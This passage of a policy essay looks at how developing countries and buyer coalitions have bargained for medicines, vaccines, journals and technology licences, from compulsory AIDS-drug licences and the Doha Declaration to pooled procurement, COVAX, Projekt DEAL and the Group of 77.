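| El Salvador | $6,251 | $5,583 |
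| Haiti | $12,569 | $1,484 |

Brazil had its own laboratory and, as expected, already paid far less than the others in 2001. But prices fell most in Haiti and Argentina, which had issued no licences, and hardly moved in Mexico and El Salvador. The patent holders were probably cutting prices where generics or bad publicity threatened them most. A little later, Indian companies were quoting $140 a year for generics, while leading Western companies were quoting $500 for their own brands.

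### The Doha Declaration

In 2001 the African members of the WTO began pressing for a separate declaration on patents and health, and the group supporting it grew to about 60 countries, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Access to Medicines and the Doha WTO*. The United States tried to divide the group by offering sub-Saharan African countries a five-year promise not to bring complaints over AIDS drugs, and the poorest countries a longer exemption from drug patents. The group stayed together, and the poorest countries still got the exemption.

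World Trade Organization members adopted the Doha Declaration on public health on 14 November 2001. It confirms that each government may choose its grounds for issuing compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. It also gave the poorest countries until 2016 to start granting and enforcing drug patents, a deadline that members later extended to 2033.

The two sides had argued over the verb in the main sentence. Doctors Without Borders (2001) reported from the conference that African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, backed by eight campaign groups, wanted a statement that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health. The final wording is that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" them from doing so, which reads more like an interpretation of the treaty than an exception to it.

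Many in the drug industry soon concluded that they had lost little. *TRIPS deal* (2001), in the trade publication BioCentury, called the campaigners' victory mostly symbolic. *Patents and pills, power and procedure* (Shadlen, 2004) agrees that the coalition lacked the power to rewrite TRIPS, and sees its aim as clarifying existing rights and making them harder for powerful states to ignore. Twenty years later, South Centre (2021), a think tank set up by developing countries, found that the declaration had helped governments use these rights, though not in full.

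A clarification can be quite valuable even if it changes no rule, because it makes retaliation harder to justify. This one also cost the companies much less than shorter patents would have, which may be why they and their governments accepted it.

### Why a weak coalition won

In the chapter *Reframing the issue*, Odell and Susan Sell (Odell, 2006) give most of the credit for the gains that a coalition with no obvious power made against careful opposition to the way it reframed the issue. The companies had presented TRIPS as a defence of property against theft, but the coalition presented it as a question of whether people with AIDS would get treatment. Few politicians in rich countries wanted to defend high prices on those terms. The coalition also stayed united and had allies in rich countries. Oxfam ran a campaign called *Cut the Cost*, while other groups drafted submissions and trained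 delegates.

One rival explanation is the anthrax scare. In October 2001, after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. Three weeks later, American negotiators at Doha had to explain why poorer countries should not make the same threat. This must have helped the poorer countries, but the companies had dropped the South African case in April and the United States had dropped its complaint against Brazil in June, months before the first anthrax letter.

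The United States and the EU also badly wanted to launch a new round of trade talks, after failing to do so in Seattle in 1999. Lewis reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that the dispute over medicines threatened the whole conference. This gave the coalition leverage unrelated to health. But the Like-Minded Group had the same leverage at the same conference, and it broke up having won little. The wish for a trade round therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it probably made delay worse for the rich countries.

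India's generic industry explains prices better than it explains the declaration. Without Cipla and its competitors, most governments would have had a right to copies that nobody was making. But the industry had existed for decades without leading to a concession on patents, so something else must have changed in 2001.

Halabi is the most sceptical about reframing. He argues that health arguments achieve little by themselves, and that middle-income countries such as Brazil, India, South Africa and Thailand won the gains because they were big enough to extract concessions. His account fits the price cuts, which Brazil obtained largely by itself, better than it fits the South African case, where the US government changed its position under pressure from its own citizens.

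### Prices before and after

About twenty countries have issued a compulsory licence or publicly considered one since the WTO began, according to *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19*. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Year | Country and drug | What the government did | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | United States, Cipro (anthrax) | Threatened to override the patent | $1.77 a tablet | $0.95 a tablet |
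| 2001 | Brazil, nelfinavir (HIV) | Announced a licence, then dropped it | Roche's earlier price | 40% lower |
| About 2003 | Brazil, Glivec (leukaemia) | Threatened a licence | $19 a dose | $13 a dose |
| 2007 | Thailand, lopinavir/ritonavir (HIV) | Issued a licence | $2,200 a year | $1,000 a year |
| 2007 | Brazil, efavirenz (HIV) | Issued a licence | $580 a year | $165 a year |
| 2012 | India, Nexavar (cancer) | Issued a licence | 280,000 rupees a month | 8,800 rupees a month |
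| 2024 | Colombia, dolutegravir (HIV) | Issued a licence | 410,000 pesos | 14,000 pesos |

In these cases licences cut prices more than threats did. Merck offered Brazil only 30% off efavirenz in 2007, perhaps because Brazil had threatened several licences without issuing one. The Indian copies that Brazil then bought were 72% cheaper. The Colombian figures come from Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues, whose foundation defended the licence in court, in *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* (2026). Colombia bought its generics through a regional purchasing fund, so the licence may not explain all of the 97% fall in price.

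Famous cases are likely to be the successful ones. *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* (Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger, 2026) compares sales and list prices after 39 licences for HIV drugs in 11 countries between 2002 and 2022 with those in countries that had issued none. After a licence, prices were lower by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely prices normally vary), and sales were higher by about the same amount. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect on prices could be close to zero. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences, and the rise in sales in the other countries was small enough to be due to chance.

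The study probably understates the effect of licences. Its data leave out purchases through government tenders and donor programmes, which supply many of the AIDS drugs in poorer countries. It also assumes that a licence in one country doesn't affect prices in the others. But when Thailand licensed lopinavir/ritonavir, its maker, Abbott Laboratories, offered the $1,000 price to more than forty countries. Those countries paid less because of a dispute that Thailand had taken on alone, and their lower prices make the licence look less effective in the study's comparison.

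### An export system that almost nobody used

TRIPS required production under compulsory licences to be mainly for the domestic market. A country without drug factories could therefore issue a licence and still have no one to buy the medicine from. At Doha, WTO members promised to solve this quickly, and in August 2003 they agreed on a system under which one country can license production for export to another.

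The system has produced one delivery. The Canadian company Apotex sent Rwanda 260,000 packs of an AIDS combination drug in 2008 and 2009, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. In 2021 Bolivia tried to import Covid-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, but that company never got the licence it needed.

Morin and Gold (2010) interviewed 54 people involved for *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* and concluded that the negotiators had knowingly agreed to an unworkable system. Everyone had publicly committed to consensus, and nobody wanted the blame for breaking it. The generic manufacturers, who were supposed to make the drugs, saw little profit in the system and stayed largely out of the talks. Abbott, whom campaign groups often hired to help developing countries, thought the paperwork fairly routine and expected the trouble to come from threats against countries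 that used the system.

The system's failure also has a less discouraging explanation. India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005, so for years countries without factories could buy a drug from India if it was not patented in their own country. The failure is more informative about newer drugs, which Indian companies can't freely copy.

### Retaliation and bilateral deals

Thailand licensed efavirenz in November 2006, and lopinavir/ritonavir and a heart drug two months later. Abbott Laboratories responded by withdrawing its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of lopinavir/ritonavir that didn't need refrigeration. In April 2007 the US government moved Thailand to its "priority watch list" of countries with weak patent protection. Thailand kept the licences, and Abbott made its $1,000 offer the same month. Thailand had issued the licences on its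 own, however, and the Doha coalition had no arrangement for defending members that used the rights it had won.

Frederick Abbott suggested in 2003 that several small countries in different regions should issue licences at the same time, with larger countries promising support. He also proposed treating threats by a patent holder as an abuse of its market power under competition law. That year, South Africa's competition authority accused GSK and Boehringer Ingelheim of overcharging for AIDS drugs, and both companies agreed to license generic producers. According to *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*, those generics supplied part of the public treatment programme that began in 2004.

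Benvenisti and Downs worry more about concessions than about punishment. They compare a price cut to a pressure valve because it satisfies an angry government without changing the rules for the next one. In their example, the United States pressed South Korea to pay the average price in the richest countries for Glivec, a Swiss company's drug, and to refuse a licence, apparently to avoid a precedent that might hurt American companies. Brazil then won its lower price, but this did not help South Korea.

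Rich countries can also use bilateral treaties to recover what they conceded at the WTO. They offer one developing country better access to their market in exchange for stricter patent rules than TRIPS requires. Its leaders can announce a success, while the cost of the drugs rises slowly over many years. Benvenisti and Downs note that the market access also loses value as rich countries sign similar treaties with the country's competitors. A coalition that depends on two or three large members can lose its strength if each of them signs such a treaty.

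Jordan, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2000, is the best-documented case. Its new rules included data exclusivity, which for some years stops generic companies from using the original company's trial results to get their copies approved. A compulsory licence for the patent doesn't automatically remove this obstacle. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* (Tenni, Moir and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies which found that data exclusivity kept generics from competing with 79% of the medicines that 21 multinationals launched in Jordan between 2001 and 2006. The delay in generics cost private buyers about $18 million in 2004 alone. Across 91 studies from many countries, stricter rules were generally associated with higher prices and longer delays.

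### The Covid-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend the parts of TRIPS that covered products for preventing and treating Covid-19. About 100 countries were sympathetic. *Global health diplomacy at the intersection of trade and health* lists nine members that did not support the proposal, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Brazil, which had led the campaign over AIDS drugs. The WTO can grant a waiver by a three-quarters vote, though it normally waits for consensus, and 100 of its 164 members would not have been enough for either.

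The sponsors narrowed their request in May 2021, and by then they had more than 60 co-sponsors. The US government supported a waiver for vaccines alone. In 2022 the United States, the EU, India and South Africa worked out a compromise, which the members adopted that June. The compromise made it easier, for five years, for developing countries to license Covid-19 vaccines for export. It did not cover tests or treatments, and the members missed their six-month deadline for deciding whether to add them.

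In *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Public Good in COVID-19*, Fischer, Vitale and colleagues analysed the legal texts, public statements and press coverage. They found that waivers are neither legally complicated nor new, yet the talks overran their 90-day limit by almost two years. Both sides described the issue in increasingly high-stakes terms. That got the attention of presidents and prime ministers, but it pushed other solutions aside and made a meaningful compromise harder, which suited the waiver's opponents.

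The 2020 campaign made much the same moral argument as the one in 2001, so reframing alone can't be enough. At Doha, the rich countries needed an agreement within days to launch their trade round. In 2020 they already had vaccines on order, and each month of delay hurt the coalition. It also lacked Brazil, the member that had done most to make its threats believable.

The waiver would probably have done less than its supporters hoped, at least in the first year. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market. A chemist can work out how to make most pills from the pill and the patent, but making a new type of vaccine takes equipment, trained staff and methods that its developer has never published. Neither a licence nor a waiver obliges the developer to teach those methods.

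### When another source gives leverage

The alternative maker must be able to produce the drugs now, or soon enough to affect the negotiations. Brazil's state laboratory had already worked out how to copy the drugs when the minister made his threats. A group of small countries could jointly support one such laboratory and pay it to make trial batches before the talks begin.

The legal right to make a medicine has to cover everything the maker needs. For an AIDS pill, the maker mostly needed rights to the patent, but newer medicines may also require trial data and manufacturing methods. A licence to copy a frontier AI model would be useless without its secret weights, so open-weight models are the closest equivalent to generic medicines.

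Finally, the government has to be able to bear the retaliation. Benvenisti and Downs think South Korea could probably have made Glivec more easily than Brazil could. But South Korea relied on the United States for defence and as an export market, and it paid $6 more a dose than Brazil did. The ten Latin American countries that bargained jointly for AIDS drugs paid less than half as much as a Caribbean group had a year earlier, but apparently no less than Brazil, which had bargained alone.

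## Buying together: medicines, journals and patent licences

Most buying groups combine their members' orders and ask for better terms, without ever threatening to copy a product or cut off a supplier. Researchers can measure the results more easily than for oil or the Doha Declaration, because the same pill often sells at one price to a group and at another to a buyer on its own. For medicines, the best studies find an average saving of roughly 15% to 30%. The saving depends heavily on how many companies sell the product and whether members actually buy through the group.

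### From shared price lists to a single order

Barton, Berger and Clark (2022), in *The How of Pooled Procurement*, describe four forms of pooled purchasing:

| Form | What members do together | What each member still does | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buying | Share prices and information about suppliers | Negotiates and buys | Disclosing what it pays |
| Coordinated buying | Research the market and track suppliers' performance | Negotiates and buys | Staff time as well |
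| Group contracting | Vet suppliers and negotiate prices | Places its own orders | Using the group's contracts |
| Central purchasing | Invite bids, sign contracts and order through one office | Forecasts its needs and pays | Reliable forecasts, money on time and few outside purchases |

Buying groups differ in how far they restrict members' outside purchases. Nemzoff, Chalkidou and Over (2019), in *Aggregating Demand for Pharmaceuticals is Appealing, but Pooling Is Not a Panacea*, report that the six Gulf states must buy more than 60% of their vaccines through their group. A scheme for ten small Eastern Caribbean states bars members from buying the drugs it covers elsewhere, though some do so anyway. Those states committed a third of their yearly drug budgets before the scheme began, according to Parmaksiz, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines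 and vaccines*. Barton and colleagues put the scheme's savings at more than 20%.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, has run a central fund for vaccines since 1979. Under its operating manual, PAHO (2025), health ministries have six weeks every year to enter the vaccines they will need the following year. PAHO adds up the forecasts and usually invites international bids for long-term supply agreements. A ministry short of cash can order on credit and pay within 60 days of the invoice. To join the fund, a ministry needs a line for vaccines in the national budget and a plan covering at least five years. Unpaid bills reduce the credit available to everyone else, so members have a reason to care about one another's finances.

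### What the savings look like in the data

*Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) covers 40 medicines in seven countries, mostly from 2015 to 2017. The most useful evidence comes from the Philippines, Serbia and South Africa, where some public bodies bought through a central contract and others bought for themselves. For nine common drugs in the Philippines, the average price per dose was 11 cents through the central contract and 46 cents for public bodies buying separately. The gap was much smaller in South Africa.

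In a comparison of the same product in the same country and year, prices were about 33% lower under central buying. This may overstate the effect, because governments may choose to centralise the drugs on which they expect to save most. After a statistical correction for this, the saving was 15%.

The saving also shrank where fewer companies sold the drugs. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares, which reaches 100% for a monopoly. With the correction, the saving disappeared at an index of 46%, about the level of a market where two companies hold 48% each. About a fifth of the markets in the study were more concentrated than that. Without the correction the threshold was 87%, so the exact point is uncertain. Generic versions existed for nearly all the drugs in the data, so the results are weaker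 evidence about new patented drugs.

Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied pooled drug buying across borders. They used records of purchases in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017, all paid for by the Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They compared what a country paid for the same drug in years when it bought directly from manufacturers and in years when it used a pool. Prices were 30% lower through the Global Fund's own pool and 23% lower through UN agencies. An alternative method, meant to account for countries choosing when to pool, gave reductions of 21% and 16%.

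The international pools saved more where sellers were concentrated:

| Same drug, compared with buying direct | Global Fund pool | UN agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | 30% lower | 23% lower |
| Few sellers | 37% lower | 29% lower |
| Many sellers | 20% lower | 15% lower |
| Countries buying small volumes | 43% lower | 32% lower |
| Countries buying large volumes | 22% lower | 17% lower |

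Dubois and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for pooling within a country. The most likely explanation is that a ministry that combines its hospitals' orders is still a small customer of a company that sells worldwide, while an international pool may account for much of the company's sales. The Global Drug Facility, a pool for tuberculosis drugs, fits this explanation. Barton and colleagues report that its share of the world market for one class of drugs rose from 26% to 43% between 2010 and 2012, and prices fell by as much as 24%. For another class, its share fell from 37% to 19%, and prices rose by 7%. Two classes are too few to prove much, and other factors may have changed both the shares and the prices.

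Orders through the Global Fund's pool also took about 105 days longer to arrive than direct orders, which took 132 days on average, because the pool waits until it has enough orders to earn the lower price. However, the share of pooled deliveries that missed their scheduled date was 26 percentage points lower. A country facing an epidemic might reasonably pay more to buy direct.

Evidence from China suggests that pooled purchasing may raise prices for buyers outside the pool. *The impact of procurement mechanisms on medicines price with a global perspective* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies, 40 of them about China's national drug purchasing, and found modest price cuts on average for the drugs the programmes selected. But the prices of some unselected drugs rose in China, especially those of close substitutes.

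### The lowest-price clause

Besides a volume discount, PAHO's vaccine fund has always required suppliers to charge every member the same price and to promise the fund the lowest price they offer anyone.

The fund's members seem to pay less for vaccines. PAHO's *The Revolving Fund for Access to Vaccines, an Engine of Equity* estimates that they would have paid 75% more outside the fund for 13 routine vaccines between 2018 and 2022. PAHO says that similar countries elsewhere pay two or three times as much for one pneumonia vaccine. These are the fund's own figures, and its members may differ from the other countries in ways that affect prices.

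The clause can discourage suppliers from offering lower prices to countries poorer than PAHO's members, because it entitles the fund to those prices too. Suppose a company sells the fund 50 million doses at $14 and could sell another 30 million to the poorest countries at $3. The extra sales would bring in $90 million, but the company would also have to charge the fund $3 and would lose $550 million, so it would do better not to offer the $3 price.

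PAHO's *The Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (2009) reports that in 2008 the only maker of a new pneumonia vaccine charged the fund $26.35 a dose. Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in the poorest countries, had agreed to support Guyana, Honduras and Nicaragua, but it wanted prices to vary with a country's income and refused to cover the extra cost. The manufacturer offered 3.1 million free doses to Rwanda and Gambia but none to the Americas, and the three countries waited more than a year. The World Bank objected that the fund's lowest-price clause would stop manufacturers from offering their best price to the poorest countries.

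Some companies also got round the clause by selling the same vaccine to Gavi in different packaging, so that it no longer counted as the same product, according to *The Right Shot*, a 2012 report by Doctors Without Borders. PAHO now claims only that its price for the pneumonia vaccine is the lowest among countries that Gavi does not support. A coalition that wants such a clause should exempt sales to poorer countries from the start.

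### Guaranteeing the orders: lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, prevents HIV infection with two injections a year. Its American list price is more than $28,000 a year, according to Bloomberg's *Gates-Backed Effort to Widen Use of $40 HIV Prevention Shot* (2025). In September 2025 two Indian companies, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, agreed to supply generic versions for about $40 a year in poorer countries. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2025), which helped arrange the Dr. Reddy's deal, said the drug would be available at that price in 120 countries from 2027. Patients also need a starting course of pills, at no more than $17, according to UNAIDS (2025).

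A manufacturer has to pay for equipment and approvals before it knows how many people will want the drug, so it will either wait or charge enough to recover its costs from a small number of patients. The Gates Foundation therefore gave Hetero money in advance and guaranteed its sales volume. The foundation had invested more than $80 million in speeding up generic lenacapavir, according to *Broader access urged for affordable HIV drug*. As with the unbuilt production line in the earlier example, somebody had to cover the fixed cost, and here the foundation did so instead of the buyers.

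The guarantee explains only part of the price. Gilead had already given six generic companies royalty-free licences in 2024 (O'Neill Institute, 2025). Without those licences, the guarantee could not have led to a legal copy, and they also determine who benefits. Countries outside the 120 get nothing from the deals, which is why Third World Network's *Price must decrease for ALL, activists react to $40 generic lenacapavir* (2025) reported demands for a lower price everywhere.

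### COVAX and the European Union

In 2020 two coalitions tried to buy Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. COVAX, run by Gavi, WHO and the vaccine funder CEPI, was open to the whole world. The European Union bought for its 27 members.

Richer countries that joined COVAX paid part of the cost in advance, either $1.60 or $3.10 a dose depending on how firmly they committed to buy. Donors were to pay for 92 poorer economies. Countries in between struggled to pay. PAHO calculated that a contribution of $2 a dose, for a fifth of the population, would equal at least 130% of the yearly immunisation budget of a typical country in the region that had outgrown Gavi's support.

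By the time COVAX had money, wealthy countries had already placed orders. The United States and Britain reserved doses from AstraZeneca in May 2020, and by mid-November high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved about half of the doses then on order. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020 and the EU on 27 December, while COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India halted exports in March 2021 when infections surged there. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little under half that.

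COVAX let its members buy vaccines elsewhere, and nearly all those that could afford to did. It initially promised enough vaccine for only about a fifth of each population, and no government wanted to tell voters that it had waited for more. Each separate contract took scarce early doses that COVAX might have bought. Canada had ordered several times as many doses as it needed and was also due to receive 1.9 million from COVAX.

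The EU had stricter rules, and its governments agreed in June 2020 not to negotiate separately with any company that the European Commission was negotiating with. The Commission paid more than €2 billion in advance from the EU budget, and the members then paid for the doses they ordered. Some members breached the agreement. Germany reserved 30 million extra doses from BioNTech in September 2020, and Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, which the EU contracts didn't cover. But small members such as Malta got doses at the same time and price as Germany. By the end of August 2021 the EU had fully vaccinated 70% of its adults, while only about one person in fifty in the poorest countries had received a first dose.

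The EU was still slower than Britain, and AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected in the first quarter of 2021. The EU also had money and vaccine factories on its territory, so its rules don't fully explain its success. A binding order can also outlast the need for it. In 2023 Pfizer sued Poland over 60 million doses that the government no longer wanted.

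COVAX helped poorer countries by delivering nearly two billion vaccine doses before it closed at the end of 2023. Barton and colleagues credit it with persuading manufacturers that these countries were a serious market, though at first it had little effect on the price per dose.

### Japan's trade ministry

In 1950s Japan, the government could make companies act as a group when they licensed foreign technology, without persuading them. The companies had to pay in foreign currency, which the government rationed, so the Ministry of International Trade and Industry could block their contracts. It used this power to stop them from bidding against one another.

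The best-known case concerns the basic oxygen furnace, an Austrian invention that made steel faster than older methods. Two Japanese steelmakers, Yawata and Nippon Kokan, wanted it. In 1956 the ministry arranged for Nippon Kokan to sign the licence and share the technology with its rivals. According to Leonard Lynn's *How Japan Innovates* (1982), the Japanese companies paid about a third of a cent per ton of steel, while American companies paid up to 35 cents.

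That hundredfold gap overstates what the ministry won. The Japanese paid mainly a fixed sum, so the cost per ton fell as output grew. A fee of $1 million comes to 10 cents a ton on ten million tons and a third of a cent on 300 million. American companies also challenged the patents, and in 1968 an appeal court held the patents invalid. The ministry won a fixed fee and one contract for the whole industry, just before the industry grew enormously.

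Besides a large order, the ministry could offer foreign companies permission to do business in Japan. In 1960 IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors for a royalty of no more than 5% in return for permission to manufacture there. But central control could also delay good ideas. The ministry took months to let the small company that became Sony license the transistor. Japan relaxed most of these controls in 1968, under pressure from its trading partners.

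### German universities against Elsevier

The publishers that sell journals to universities have no direct competitors, since a chemist who needs one article can't read a different one instead. German research organisations set up a joint negotiating project, Projekt DEAL, in 2014. They wanted one national contract with each publisher that would let their staff read its journals and make their own articles free for everyone to read.

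DEAL's talks with Elsevier, the largest publisher, began in 2016 and broke down in 2018. About 200 institutions let their contracts lapse, and Elsevier cut off their access to new articles. Meanwhile, DEAL signed with Elsevier's competitors Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in 2020.

The universities held out for five years because losing access to Elsevier's journals turned out to be tolerable. In *No Deal* (2023), Nicholas Fraser and colleagues examined about 400,000 articles by researchers at the institutions involved. After the cut-off, the researchers published a smaller share of their work in Elsevier's journals but cited its articles almost as often as before. They evidently got copies in other ways, such as from colleagues, free versions online or pirate sites.

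Elsevier and DEAL reached a five-year agreement in September 2023, at roughly €2,500 for each article published in most of Elsevier's subscription journals. Germany can't count all of this as a gain, because Elsevier had already signed similar agreements in Sweden, California and Britain and might have offered Germany something comparable without a fight. The agreements with Wiley and Springer Nature are better evidence of DEAL's strength because they came early.

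### Car makers and the limits of competition law

European competition law allows rivals to negotiate jointly through a group if the supplier knows it is dealing with one. If they secretly agree on what each will pay and then buy separately, they are running an illegal buyers' cartel. In 2017 the European Commission fined three recycling companies €68 million for holding down the price of used car batteries in this way. A joint purchasing group is unlikely to raise concerns if its members together have no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept that a group may threaten to break off talks or stop ordering for a while.

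Governments have more freedom to buy together. The EU's highest court held in 2006 that a public health system that buys goods to provide free treatment is not acting as a business, so cartel rules don't apply to those purchases, though procurement law still does.

Car makers are testing how far they are permitted to negotiate patent licences together. Cars with 4G connections must use hundreds of patents to meet the technical standard. Many owners of these patents already sell their licences jointly through a company called Avanci, which charges $20 a car for 4G and $32 for 5G. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and the supplier Thyssenkrupp formed a group to negotiate jointly as buyers.

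The German competition authority said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the car makers' group for negotiating patent licences, partly because car makers account for a limited part of the demand for these patents, which phone makers and others also need. The European Commission cautiously approved the group in July 2025. Patent owners remain free to refuse joint talks and deal with each car maker separately, and the members may share only the information they need for the negotiations. The Commission then proposed to cover such groups in the licensing guidelines it was renewing for 2026, and its draft distinguished groups that negotiate openly from cartels.

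Patent owners object that a car maker, unlike a hospital without a vaccine, can keep using the technology while talks continue. A group of car makers could use this to delay payment. But owners can still sue the members one at a time, as Nokia did with Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, before the two settled in 2021.

### Conditions and warning signs

Suppliers give discounts for orders they can count on. The Global Fund's agreements lower the price only when the combined order reaches a set volume, and He and colleagues conclude that prices don't fall when the volume is too small. A group that reports its members' total spending, but not how much they have promised to spend through it, has very little to offer. Barton and colleagues also warn that adding members who pay late can raise the price for the reliable ones.

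The group must also be able to do without the deal for a while. Mexico negotiated nationally over patented AIDS drugs and got a 38% discount in 2008, but later rounds brought almost nothing, and it still paid five or six times as much as comparable countries for some drugs. Its law let only the patent holder or a licensee import the drugs, so the companies knew it could not buy them elsewhere. Before opening talks, a group should ask each member how long it could manage without a contract, and plan around the shortest time.

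A buying group that gives its whole order to the cheapest bidder may drive other suppliers out of business and find only one bidder next time, so Barton and colleagues recommend splitting large orders and reserving a small share for newcomers.

The clearest warning sign is a member that keeps its own contract with the supplier. It has less to lose if the talks fail, and may already be getting better terms than the group is asking for. Some private contracts are harmless, especially those that predate the group. The member should show its contract to the others and agree on an end date. If it refuses, the group should leave that member's purchases out of the volume it promises the supplier.

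## Using a voting majority: the Group of 77

A government that buys too little to interest a supplier still has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly. Since 1964 developing countries have tried to use their votes to get technology, money and better terms of trade. They have usually won the votes, but rich countries have ignored or later undone much of what passed. One of their best results, a fund that pays them to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, came about mainly because China and India stayed out of a treaty that rich countries needed them to join.

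### How the Group agrees on a position

According to the United Nations (2014), 75 developing countries made a joint declaration in 1963 in preparation for the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). On 15 June 1964, the day before the conference ended, 77 countries signed another, which gave the Group of 77 its name. The group says it now has 134 members. China does not consider itself a member but usually negotiates alongside the group.

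A chair speaks for the Group, and the post moves to a different region every year. Uruguay holds it in 2026. Before the early UNCTAD conferences, the African, Asian and Latin American members drew up separate regional lists of demands, and a meeting of ministers merged them into one text, as in Algiers in 1967 and Lima in 1971. Merging often meant adding the lists together, which is also how the Like-Minded Group later ended up with an agenda it couldn't trim. The Group also has to speak for members as different as Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Haiti, so its texts tend to be broad and hard to change once the talks begin.

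With 193 countries in the General Assembly, a two-thirds majority takes 129 votes if everyone votes, so a united Group can pass almost anything. But the Assembly's resolutions on trade, technology or AI are only recommendations. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends money, votes roughly follow financial contributions. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block any major decision by itself. The companies that own most of the technology the Group wants have no vote in either body, and they don't have to obey a resolution unless their home governments turn it into law.

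### A new economic order, on paper

On 1 May 1974, a few months after oil exporters quadrupled the price of oil, the General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order. The declaration set out twenty principles. Governments would have the right to nationalise foreign companies, exporters of raw materials would get prices that kept up with the cost of the manufactured goods they imported, and poor countries would get access to modern technology. The Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote, but the United States and several of its allies recorded reservations.

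In December the Assembly added a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, and France and Japan abstained. The 16 countries that opposed it or abstained included most of the world's large foreign investors.

Rich governments still agreed to negotiate, probably because they were worried about oil. Talks in Paris between 1975 and 1977 ended with an offer of $1 billion for the poorest countries. UNCTAD's staff had proposed a fund of about $6 billion to buy up surplus commodities and steady their prices. The treaty agreed in 1980 gave the fund $470 million in capital and didn't take effect until 1989. By then many members of the Group were asking the IMF for help with their debts.

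The Group had more success with tariffs. UNCTAD agreed in 1968 that rich countries should charge lower tariffs on goods from developing ones, and those countries began doing so in 1971. But each rich country chose which products to include and could withdraw the lower rates.

### The technology code

Companies that license technology often attach conditions, such as forbidding the buyer to export what it makes or requiring it to hand any improvements back to the seller. The Group wanted UNCTAD to write a code of conduct that would outlaw such terms everywhere. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in October 1978 and went through six sessions, the last in 1985.

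The Group asked for a binding code, while rich countries wanted voluntary guidelines. The Group wanted to judge a contract term by whether it held back the buyer's development, while rich countries wanted to judge it by whether it restricted competition. The two sides also couldn't agree on which country's law would settle disputes, or on whether the code would cover a company's dealings with its own subsidiaries. Consultations continued into the early 1990s, but governments never adopted the code.

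The rich countries had no reason to hurry, because without a code their companies could go on writing contracts as they liked. A government that controlled access to its own market was in a better bargaining position. Japan's trade ministry had already shown this in the 1950s, and in 1970 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru agreed to reject licences that contained many of the terms the Group objected to. But Chile left the arrangement in 1976, and the others relaxed it in the 1980s as they competed for foreign investment.

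Meanwhile the rich countries moved the subject to the trade talks that produced TRIPS, which strengthened the rights of technology owners instead of limiting them.

### Mining technology for the seabed

The Group made the most progress on technology for mining the deep seabed, where lumps of rock contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none. Governments then spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention, which created a publicly owned mining company called the Enterprise and an international authority to license seabed mining.

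Under the 1982 text, a private company that wanted a licence had to promise to supply its mining technology to the Enterprise, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market. The promise would last until the Enterprise had been producing commercially for ten years. The negotiating conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, Britain and West Germany abstained, and none of the three signed.

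The Group had reason to think that rich countries would accept the clause in exchange for the rest of the treaty. The US Navy, for example, wanted a guaranteed right for its ships and submarines to pass through straits. But President Reagan's administration argued that the treaty's navigation rules were already customary law, so the United States had those rights without joining. Most other governments accepted this in practice, and the United States lost very little by staying out.

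The Convention reached the 60 ratifications it needed in November 1993, almost all from developing countries. Those countries faced having to pay for the seabed authority without its richest expected contributors. In July 1994 governments voted 121 to none to adopt an agreement that cancelled the technology clause. The Enterprise would have to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and the authority could only ask companies and governments to cooperate. Most rich countries then joined the Convention, but the United States still hasn't.

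The Group lost less than it might seem, because nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by 1994 and the clause had never transferred any technology. Metal prices had also made mining look much less attractive than it had in the 1970s. The Group also kept another concession. A company applying for a mining licence must generally survey an area large enough for two mines, and the authority sets half of it aside for the Enterprise and developing countries. The company doesn't have to share any know-how, and the authority can enforce the rule by refusing the licence.

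### The ozone fund

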